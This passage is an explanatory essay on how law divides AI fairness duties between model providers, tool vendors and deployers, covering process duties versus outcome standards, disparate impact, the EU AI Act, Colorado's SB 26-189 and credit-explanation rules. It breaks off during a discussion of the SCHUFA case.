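# Procedural and Outcome-Based Fairness Duties in Law, and How They Divide Responsibility Between AI Providers and Deployers

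## Process duties, outcome standards, and the parties who build and use an AI system

Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and public agencies decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a benefit. The law has two main ways of making these decisions fair. It can judge the result, or it can require the decision-maker to take certain steps before and after deciding, such as testing software before use, telling people that it will assess them, or giving reasons for a refusal. AI has complicated the choice between them because several firms may now contribute to a single decision, and the firm that trained the underlying model often does not know that anyone is using it to decide about people.

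A *process duty* is a legal duty to take a step (notify, explain, assess, test, record), which a firm can meet whatever the result. An *outcome standard* is a legal rule that judges the result itself. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) favour process duties for AI with many possible uses. They decline to prescribe outcome standards, such as a requirement that a system select people from each group at a rate at least 80% of the rate for any other group.

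Suppose an employer's screening software considers 200 men and 200 women, and passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 18%. The *impact ratio*, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.6, so the employer fails an 80% standard. If the law had only required the employer to tell all 400 applicants about the software and keep its records for three years, the employer could have complied in full with the same results. Conversely, an employer that interviews equal shares of men and women but tells applicants nothing meets the outcome standard and breaches the process duty. An inspector can check a notice by reading it, but checking a selection rate requires data on who applied, which group each applicant belongs to and who got through.

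Much regulation lies between these poles. A duty of *reasonable care* requires a firm to do what a sensible firm in its position would do to prevent foreseeable harm, without prescribing particular steps or a particular result. A firm can meet this duty and still cause harm, or complete all its paperwork and still be careless. Usually nobody knows whether a firm took enough care until a court or regulator reviews what happened. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States according to Byte Back (2026), imposed this duty both on firms that build "high-risk" AI systems and on firms that use them.

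Other laws require a firm to manage its own risks by identifying what could go wrong, choosing its own controls, writing them down and keeping to them. Scholars call this management-based regulation. As with a process duty, a firm can comply and still produce a bad result. But a regulator who may reject a plan as inadequate needs some idea of what an adequate plan would achieve, so the duty indirectly depends on a view about outcomes. Colorado's 2024 act included this kind of regulation, requiring risk-management programs and impact assessments (written studies, made before a decision or deployment, of whom it may affect and how). The state has since replaced that act with a narrower one. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the replacement concentrates on disclosure and omits the programs, the assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

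### Rawls on fair procedures and fair results

Political philosophers have long asked whether a fair procedure produces a fair result. John Rawls gave the standard treatment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he distinguished three cases.

*Perfect procedural justice* requires a standard for the fair result that does not depend on the procedure, and a procedure sure to meet that standard. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally among several people. If the person who cuts the cake must take the last piece, they will cut equal pieces to get as large a piece as possible. Rawls thought such cases were rare where much is at stake.

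*Imperfect procedural justice* has an independent standard for the right outcome but no procedure that reliably reaches it. A criminal trial, for example, should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. No rules of evidence can ensure this, so a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person.

*Pure procedural justice* has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely place a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair because the betting was fair. Rawls added that the players must actually have placed the bets, so nobody can defend a distribution by pointing out that fair betting might have produced it.

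A fair procedure guarantees a fair result in perfect procedural justice, where the procedure always reaches the correct result, and in pure procedural justice, where there is no independent standard for a correct result. A trial offers no such guarantee, because there is a correct verdict and even a fair trial can fail to reach it.

Hiring looks most like the trial. If software marks down qualified applicants because they took time out of work to have children, most people would call the result unfair, however carefully the employer sent its notices and filed its records. A standard for fair outcomes can exist even though people disagree about what a fair distribution of jobs looks like, so hiring differs from the bets, where a fair procedure is all anyone can ask for. Raman and colleagues' position is consistent with this. They claim that nobody can specify fair outcomes in advance for a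 model whose uses nobody yet knows, and they concede that gathering information does not guarantee accountability.

Another difficulty is that notifying an applicant that software will rank her doesn't determine who gets the job, whereas a bet or a lottery produces its own result. Even someone who believes that hiring could be a matter of pure procedure would need a fair method of choosing, and most process duties don't regulate that method.

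### A model, a tool and an employer

A *provider* (a "developer" in Colorado's statute) is a firm that develops an AI model or system or makes it available to others. A *deployer* is a firm or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, for instance to make decisions about people. A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can perform many tasks, including ones its provider did not plan for.

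In a hypothetical example, Firm M offers a general-purpose model, which its customers instruct in ordinary language. Vendor V uses M's model to build a tool that reads and scores job applications and ranks the applicants. Employer E, a Denver warehouse company unknown to M, uses V's tool to decide whom to interview.

E is clearly a deployer and M a provider. V is harder to classify because sources use the terms differently. Raman and colleagues count any firm that integrates a model into an application as a deployer, which would include V. Their providers include online hubs that only distribute other people's models. The EU and Colorado statutes both group V with providers because it develops a system and sells it to others.

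| Party | What it can see | What it seldom sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (model) | Training data, model design, its own test results; customers' requests, if it runs the model on its own servers and its contracts let it look | Which employers use V's tool, who the applicants are, whom they hire | Training, default behaviour, terms of use, choice of customers |
| V (tool) | The tool's design, its instructions to the model, its tests; perhaps scores from many employers | M's training data; who got the job, unless employers report back | Scoring method, what information the tool takes in, which model it runs on, user instructions |
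| E (employer) | Applicants, interviews, hiring results, later performance at work | M's training data, V's instructions to the model | Job criteria, cut-off score, human review, whether to use the tool |

If 30% of E's male applicants and 18% of its female applicants reach an interview, as in the earlier example, E is the party best placed to notice the gap, provided it knows its applicants' sex. It may well not know their race or whether they have a disability. But E cannot tell what causes the gap. The model may have learned from M's training data to prefer the way men describe their work, or V may have told it to reward unbroken employment. E's own job criteria may be at fault, or the two groups of applicants may differ in relevant experience. V could investigate by changing the names on otherwise identical applications and comparing the scores. M could run the same test, but only if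 it knew that someone was using its model to score applications and roughly what instructions they gave it.

The ability to fix problems is just as divided among M, V and E. If the problem comes from M's training, E has only blunt remedies: it can lower the cut-off, have a person read the rejected applications, or stop using the tool. V can rewrite its instructions or switch to another model, but only M can retrain the current one.

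A firm's role can also change. Raman and colleagues point out that a deployer that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may also become a provider under EU law. Suppose E stopped using V and built its own screening tool on M's model. E would be both provider and deployer of that tool under the EU's AI Act, but only a deployer under Colorado law, because Colorado's definition of "developer" excludes a firm that builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else.

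### Three senses of allocating responsibility

"Allocating responsibility" between M, V and E can mean any of three things. It can mean assigning *tasks*, such as testing the tool, writing the instructions and telling the applicant. It can mean establishing *answerability*, which determines whom a regulator can investigate or an applicant can sue. It can also mean working out who bears the *cost* of the harm once all fines, damages, contractual claims and insurance claims are settled.

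The party that performs a task may not be the one that owes the legal duty or bears the loss when the task goes wrong. Suppose the law requires E to explain its decisions to rejected applicants, and E pays V to send the explanations. V's mail server fails and nobody receives one. Although V had agreed to do the task, the regulator pursues E because the statute placed the duty on E. E can then try to recover its loss from V, but whether it succeeds depends on their contract and on whether V can pay.

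Process duties assign tasks to particular parties and make them answerable for tasks left undone. They do not necessarily determine who is answerable for discrimination that occurs after all the tasks are done. Colorado law treats these questions separately. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties in its new statute, so an applicant who never got a notice cannot sue over it. An applicant who suffered discrimination can sue under existing anti-discrimination law, and the new statute divides fault between developers and deployers.

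### The EU AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its main duties to uses of AI. A *high-risk system* is usually an AI system put to a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment. V would therefore have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system and E those of a deployer, while M falls under separate duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act to move their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU product law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before the December date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. V could thus sell its tool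 in November 2027 and stay outside the requirements as long as nobody substantially modified it later. If V intended the tool for public authorities, however, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030. The same amendment widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but it does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), signed into law on 14 May 2026, covers technology that materially influences a *consequential decision*, in substance a decision on access to or the terms of a job, loan, home, insurance, health care, education or public benefit. Its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. V must give E documentation of the tool's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations. An *intended use*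 is one for which a provider designed, documented, marketed or contracted its system. E must notify applicants that it uses the tool and, within thirty days of turning one down, describe the part the tool played. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for review by a person. These are process duties, and none of them limits the gap between two groups' selection rates. M counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted its model for use in such a tool, but not if V built the model into the tool without M's actual knowledge. The law does not exempt small firms, and according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), it also covers nonprofits.

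The Colorado act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day. Davis Polk says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. The attorney general's first formal draft is dated 11 August 2026, and the office has committed to adopting rules before the new year, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. That draft extended obligations to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back, which matters to a firm in V's position. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the rules were still proposals at the public hearing on 26 October.

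One dispute at that stage bears on E. Under the October draft, a tool's output would be presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently. The objection has some force, though the draft would let E rebut the presumption with evidence of such an independent review. Crenshaw also reports the attorney general's assurance that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and reasonably complains that the assurance is not binding.

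Enforcement will probably start late. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the grounds as free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The federal government joined the suit in support of xAI. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement, with the agreement of xAI and the attorney general. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. Once the attorney general adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law while the case proceeds. The attorney general may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the rules arrive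 in late December, xAI's deadline falls in late January, and E's duties will probably be in force for some weeks or months before anyone can enforce them. The order restrains only the attorney general, so an applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing law in the meantime.

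## Why the law rarely fixes a fair outcome for AI

A woman who sues E over V's ranking tool would probably claim *disparate impact*, which is unlawful discrimination through a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Disparate impact is closer to an outcome standard than any other general American rule on hiring, but it does not set a figure that an employer must reach.

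The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it thought Congress had aimed the act at the "consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

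### Three steps and no quota

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now goes through three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion written to narrow the doctrine, takes these steps from the statute's text.

The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups; an imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court required them to identify the hiring practice responsible. E's applicant would have to show that V's tool, rather than E's own job criteria or a difference in experience, produced the interview rates of 30% for men and 18% for women.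 Much of the evidence would be in V's hands, but under the 1991 act the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

E must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. E might produce a study showing that the people the tool ranked highest later did the best work. If the tool rewards unbroken employment, E would need evidence that unbroken employment predicts good work in a warehouse.

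Even if E succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that E refuses to adopt and that would serve E equally well with less disparity. The same tool without its score for employment gaps might qualify, if it predicts performance just as accurately. The applicant has to find the alternative, whether or not E looked for one.

A gap of twelve percentage points can therefore be lawful if E justifies it, even though a smaller, unjustified gap can be unlawful. Title VII states that employers have no duty to prefer members of a group because of a statistical imbalance. An employer that corrects an imbalance directly may even break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, because it lacked a strong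 basis in evidence for believing it would have lost a disparate impact case. The 1991 act also bars employers from adjusting test scores, or setting different cut-offs, by race or sex. E therefore could not add points to every woman's total, though it could drop the employment-gap score for everyone.

### The four-fifths rule

The 80% figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with three other federal agencies in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a disparity that calls for justification. If an employer selects 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. The employer would have had to select 48% of the women to reach 0.80. New York City requires employers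 to publish the same ratio for hiring software but sets no minimum.

The ratio is a rough guide, and the guidelines allow agencies to depart from it. If five men and five women apply and the employer picks three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman would have made it 1.0, so one can infer little from it. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 60% for men and 50% for women, the ratio passes at 0.83, yet the gap is about fourteen times its standard error and chance cannot plausibly explain it.

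The rule has never bound the courts. The EEOC says it can make binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so guidelines on what counts as discrimination are an interpretation that a judge may reject. The agency now intends to withdraw the guidelines. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional. It objected in particular to the validation studies they require from employers whose selection methods produce a disparity. One kind of study needs 34 "essential" items of documentation. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the final rule had not yet appeared.

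Other agencies could keep using the guidelines after the EEOC withdraws its part of them. A court could still accept a ratio of 0.70 as evidence at the first step of a claim, because the statute itself requires proof of a disparity.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A legislature that wanted a firmer rule would have to decide what to equalise. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates. Other measures compare how often a system is right or wrong about people in each group. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that some of these measures are mathematically incompatible. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published one of the simplest demonstrations of this in 2017.

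Suppose a tool passes or rejects applicants, and suppose someone could later discover which of them were able to do the job. Four quantities describe its performance for any group:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group's applicants who can do the job.
- The *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of capable applicants whom the tool passes.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of passed applicants who are capable.
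- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of incapable applicants whom the tool passes.

These quantities are not independent. In a group of N applicants, pN are capable and the tool passes TPR × pN of them. Among the applicants it passes, the ratio of incapable to capable people is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The tool therefore passes TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV incapable people. Dividing by the total number of incapable applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

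FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. The table shows an example with 1,000 applicants in each group and both PPV and TPR set at 0.8.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Capable applicants passed | 400 | 160 |
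| All applicants passed | 500 | 200 |
| Incapable applicants passed | 100 | 40 |
| Incapable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A capable applicant has an 80% chance of passing in either group, and those who pass are equally likely to be capable in either group. But an incapable applicant from group A is four times as likely to pass as one from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the tool also fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.4. The firm could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by passing 160 of its incapable applicants. Then only half of the people it passed from group B could do the job, compared with 80% from group A.

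How much unequal false positive rates matter depends on what a false positive does to people. In hiring it benefits the applicant, but in fraud detection it can lead to a false accusation. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authorities began using an algorithm in 2013 to look for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims, with nationality as a risk factor. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and made them repay large sums. A law on fraud software might sensibly require equal false positive rates across groups, while a law on hiring software might require equal true positive rates, so that capable applicants have the same chance whatever their group.

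A legislature can still make such a choice. Chouldechova's identity shows only that a law cannot demand equality on all three measures at once when base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. A statute could name one measure, or allow a limited gap on each of several. More accurate tools also reduce the conflict. If PPV in the example rises to 0.95 for both groups, the false positive rates fall to about 4% and 1%, and the gap between them shrinks from fifteen points to about three.

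The base rates may also be biased. An employer usually judges who "can do the job" from supervisors' ratings or from who stayed in the job. If supervisors underrate people from group B, some of the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 comes from unfair treatment, and a measure that takes those rates as given will reproduce that unfairness.

A law that requires a firm to test for bias without naming a measure makes it easier to engage in the "fairness hacking" Meding describes, in which a developer tries several measures and reports the one that makes its system look fair. For example, V could truthfully advertise the tool in the table as equally accurate for both groups and never mention the selection rates.

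### Disparity in context under EU law

Under EU law, too, the test is whether a disadvantage is sufficiently justified, and there is no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Two directives from 2000, one on racial and ethnic origin and one on employment, distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone less favourably on a protected ground than another person in a comparable situation, and Meding points out that it requires no intent. *Indirect discrimination* is putting a group at a particular disadvantage through an apparently neutral practice, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

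Suppose a warehouse in Rotterdam used V's tool, and the tool marked down applications written in imperfect Dutch, so that applicants of foreign origin did worse. The warehouse might say that its workers have to understand written safety warnings, which is a legitimate aim. A court would then ask whether workers need to write well to understand a warning, and whether a short reading test would be enough. A publisher hiring copy editors could use the same tool and produce the same gap between groups, but it would have a much better defence because copy editors need to write correct Dutch.

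The European Court of Justice has considered statistics without setting a numerical threshold. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that denied protection against unfair dismissal to most workers with less than two years' service. In the year the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court did not think that gap looked considerable on its face, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. American agencies do have a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, but they would not have pursued this case under it because the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89.

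The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also leaves the fair outcome open. It prohibits discrimination but requires courts and legislators to balance that right proportionately against others, and Meding describes the balancing as case by case. This is easier for judges, who see the facts of one dispute after the event, than for V, which has to fix a scoring method before it knows which employers will use the tool or what jobs they will fill. It is also unclear which groups V should compare. A tool might treat women as a whole and older people as a whole acceptably but still discriminate against older women, and the Court has not settled whether it recognises such intersectional discrimination.

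The AI Act does not define bias, specify a fairness measure or set a maximum tolerable gap. Once its high-risk duties begin in December 2027, V will have to examine its training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them. Meding expects technical standards, still in preparation, to make these duties more specific.

Deman argues that the Act is best understood as product-safety regulation. On this view, the Act treats bias as a technical fault and leaves existing law to decide whether anyone has suffered discrimination. Deman also finds a gap in the Act's treatment of emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system. V could therefore pass every check the Act requires, and E could still lose a discrimination case over its use of V's tool.

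### The federal retreat in the United States

American law had a numerical guide and a settled doctrine, and the federal government has tried for the past two years to dismantle both. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, including under Title VII.

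A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the agencies started with the regulations and enforcement decisions they controlled. On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The EEOC decided to stop investigating disparate impact. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, has criticised the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI in employment decisions.

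The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion supplied a constitutional argument for going further. It argues chiefly that employers who fear liability for disparities will hire by race to avoid them, so the government causes the discrimination it forbids. The opinion would therefore use disparate impact only to detect probable intent to discriminate. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the applicant would have to prove causation strictly and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative. E could then defend V's tool by showing little more than a plausible link between employment gaps and reliability.

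Recent Supreme Court cases give this argument some support. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, the Court warned that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants towards quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a results-based section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But the argument is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer, Duke Power, lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the company's history of segregation made intent a serious possibility anyway. That may be historically accurate, but the Court did not base its decision on it. "Business necessity" is also hard to read as "convenient" or "helpful".

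The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The firm expects defendants to try the opinion's arguments in court.

Federal rules have changed most in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version expressly eliminates the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. HousingWire quotes the CFPB as saying that the act "does not authorize" disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responds that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted it throughout.

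On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit, according to a Law360 headline (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The courts will probably have to decide for themselves what the credit statute means. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they may not defer to an agency's reading merely because a statute is ambiguous (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). This weakens the CFPB's new rule, as it would have weakened the old one.

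The federal position is less drastic in housing. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. The Supreme Court already recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*, so landlords and mortgage lenders would remain exposed to them even without the regulations. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, advises lenders to continue disparate impact analysis for that reason and because many states impose the same liability.

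Title VII's text has not changed either, and private applicants can still sue under it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a company that supplies screening software, a federal judge in July 2024 dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is one of the few tools available against unfair hiring software. Burrows once chaired the EEOC and began applying that law to AI there, so the view is not neutral, but the *Mobley* ruling supports it. However, applicants can no longer rely on the EEOC to investigate. A rejected applicant knows only her own result, so she has to find the selection rates herself.

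Some states are trying to fill the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Office of Legal Counsel raised much the same objection to the EEOC's guidelines. If the challenge succeeds, other states' rules may be vulnerable too.

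### Three reasons for a missing standard

A law on AI may lack an outcome standard because measures of fairness conflict, because nobody knows what people will use the system for, or because lawmakers decided against one. The remedy depends on which reason applies.

If fairness measures conflict, a legislature can choose between them. It should choose separately for each kind of decision because the harm from errors differs. A hiring statute might require similar true positive rates across groups but accept unequal selection rates. Someone will lose under any choice, which is a good reason for an elected body to make it openly rather than leave it to V.

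M has difficulty meeting an outcome standard because it does not know how its model will be used. Before someone uses the model to make a decision, there are no applicants, no selection rates and no definition of a capable person, so fairness cannot be measured. But V knows that its tool ranks job applicants, and E knows which jobs they want. Raman and colleagues' case against prescribing outcomes for general-purpose AI is therefore much stronger for M than for V or E. Lawmakers could apply an outcome standard at the point where the use becomes known, and require M to give V and E the information they need to meet it.

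Neither explanation accounts for Colorado's SB 26-189. Its drafters named hiring, lending and housing, so they knew which uses they were regulating, and nothing in the mathematics prevented them from picking a measure. They chose to regulate disclosure and leave disparities to existing anti-discrimination law. The federal government goes further, objecting to liability for unequal results alone, unless they point to probable intent. Better measures and fuller documentation from M would not answer that objection, because it concerns what the law should forbid.

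## Notice and explanation to the person affected

Colorado's preference for disclosure has a long history. Well before anyone used software to rank job applicants, American courts had established what officials must tell a person before taking something from her, and when she may respond. Lawmakers later imposed similar duties on lenders, credit agencies and employers.

### Hearings, and scores nobody could check

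The US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended welfare payments. The city sent a letter with its reasons seven days ahead and accepted a written reply, but it offered an oral hearing only after payments had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that this was too late for people who might have nothing else to live on. Before ending payments, the city had to let recipients speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide based on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons.

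*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited that ruling. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports, told him their tentative reasons, and invited a written response. The Court held that his oral hearing could come after the benefits stopped. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

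Suppose an agency ends 10,000 people's benefits a year, and hearings at $150 each would cut the share of wrongful terminations from 5% to 3%. The hearings would cost $1.5 million and spare 200 people. If each mistake costs its victim $4,000, the hearings would prevent $800,000 of harm, which is less than they cost. If the victims are welfare recipients who may lose their homes, the harm might be $10,000 each, or $2 million in all, and the hearings would be worth holding. Courts don't do this arithmetic, but it shows why *Goldberg* and *Mathews* came out differently. It also shows that a procedure can satisfy the Constitution even when officials know it produces mistakes.

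Houston's public school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. The system compared the progress of a teacher's students on state tests with average progress across Texas. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not verify the scores.

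In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. A teacher's score could be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code, and the teacher could not find out. The district would not promptly correct even the errors it knew about. Each score depended on the others, so one correction meant rerunning the whole analysis and perhaps changing other teachers' ratings.

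The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the system was too irrational to use. He also did not think SAS had to reveal its formula. In his view, if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. SAS was not a defendant, but it lost an important use of its product because its customer owed teachers an explanation.

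### Why the lender said no

Due process binds only public bodies, so Congress had to create a comparable duty for private lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must send her an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the required score is not enough.

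The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. When a credit score contributed to the refusal, the lender must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender is therefore responsible for giving the reasons, while the agency must investigate disputes about the data. An employer that uses a background report must send the applicant a copy before rejecting her, so that she can object.

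Choosing the "principal" reasons is hard even for a simple scoring system that adds up points. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. If an applicant scored 100 points and needed 140, for example, the lender may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
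|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Balances relative to limits | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 37 | 38 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 18 | 33 |

Compared with people who barely qualified, the applicant fell furthest behind on balances (15 points) and length of history (12). Compared with all applicants, she fell furthest behind on payment history (22) and recent applications (18). A lender that reports two reasons could send her either pair, and she would take quite different steps to improve her chances depending on which pair she received.

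This problem is worse with a machine-learning model because its inputs interact. A high balance may count against someone only if she also has a short credit history, and then it's unclear how much of the refusal is due to each. Statistical methods can divide a score among its inputs, but the division again depends on the comparison the analyst chooses.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this strictly in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. If a decision required specific reasons, a lender could not make it with a model too complex to provide them. A lender also could not tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if it was not the true reason. If a model cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason.

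The circulars only interpreted the law, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons does not depend on guidance, because Congress wrote it into the statute. Removing the effects test in July 2026 did not repeal that duty, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft filed the next month, still builds on the federal notice. Whatever weight the circulars now carry, a lender would be unwise to use complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons.

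### When the score is the decision

In American credit law, the lender must explain its decision to the person affected. In the EU, the European Court of Justice has placed part of the duty to explain on the firm that calculates the credit score.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person can also ask under Article 15 for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

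In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, rather than SCHUFA, decided whom to refuse. The lender could not explain the score because it had not seen the calculation.

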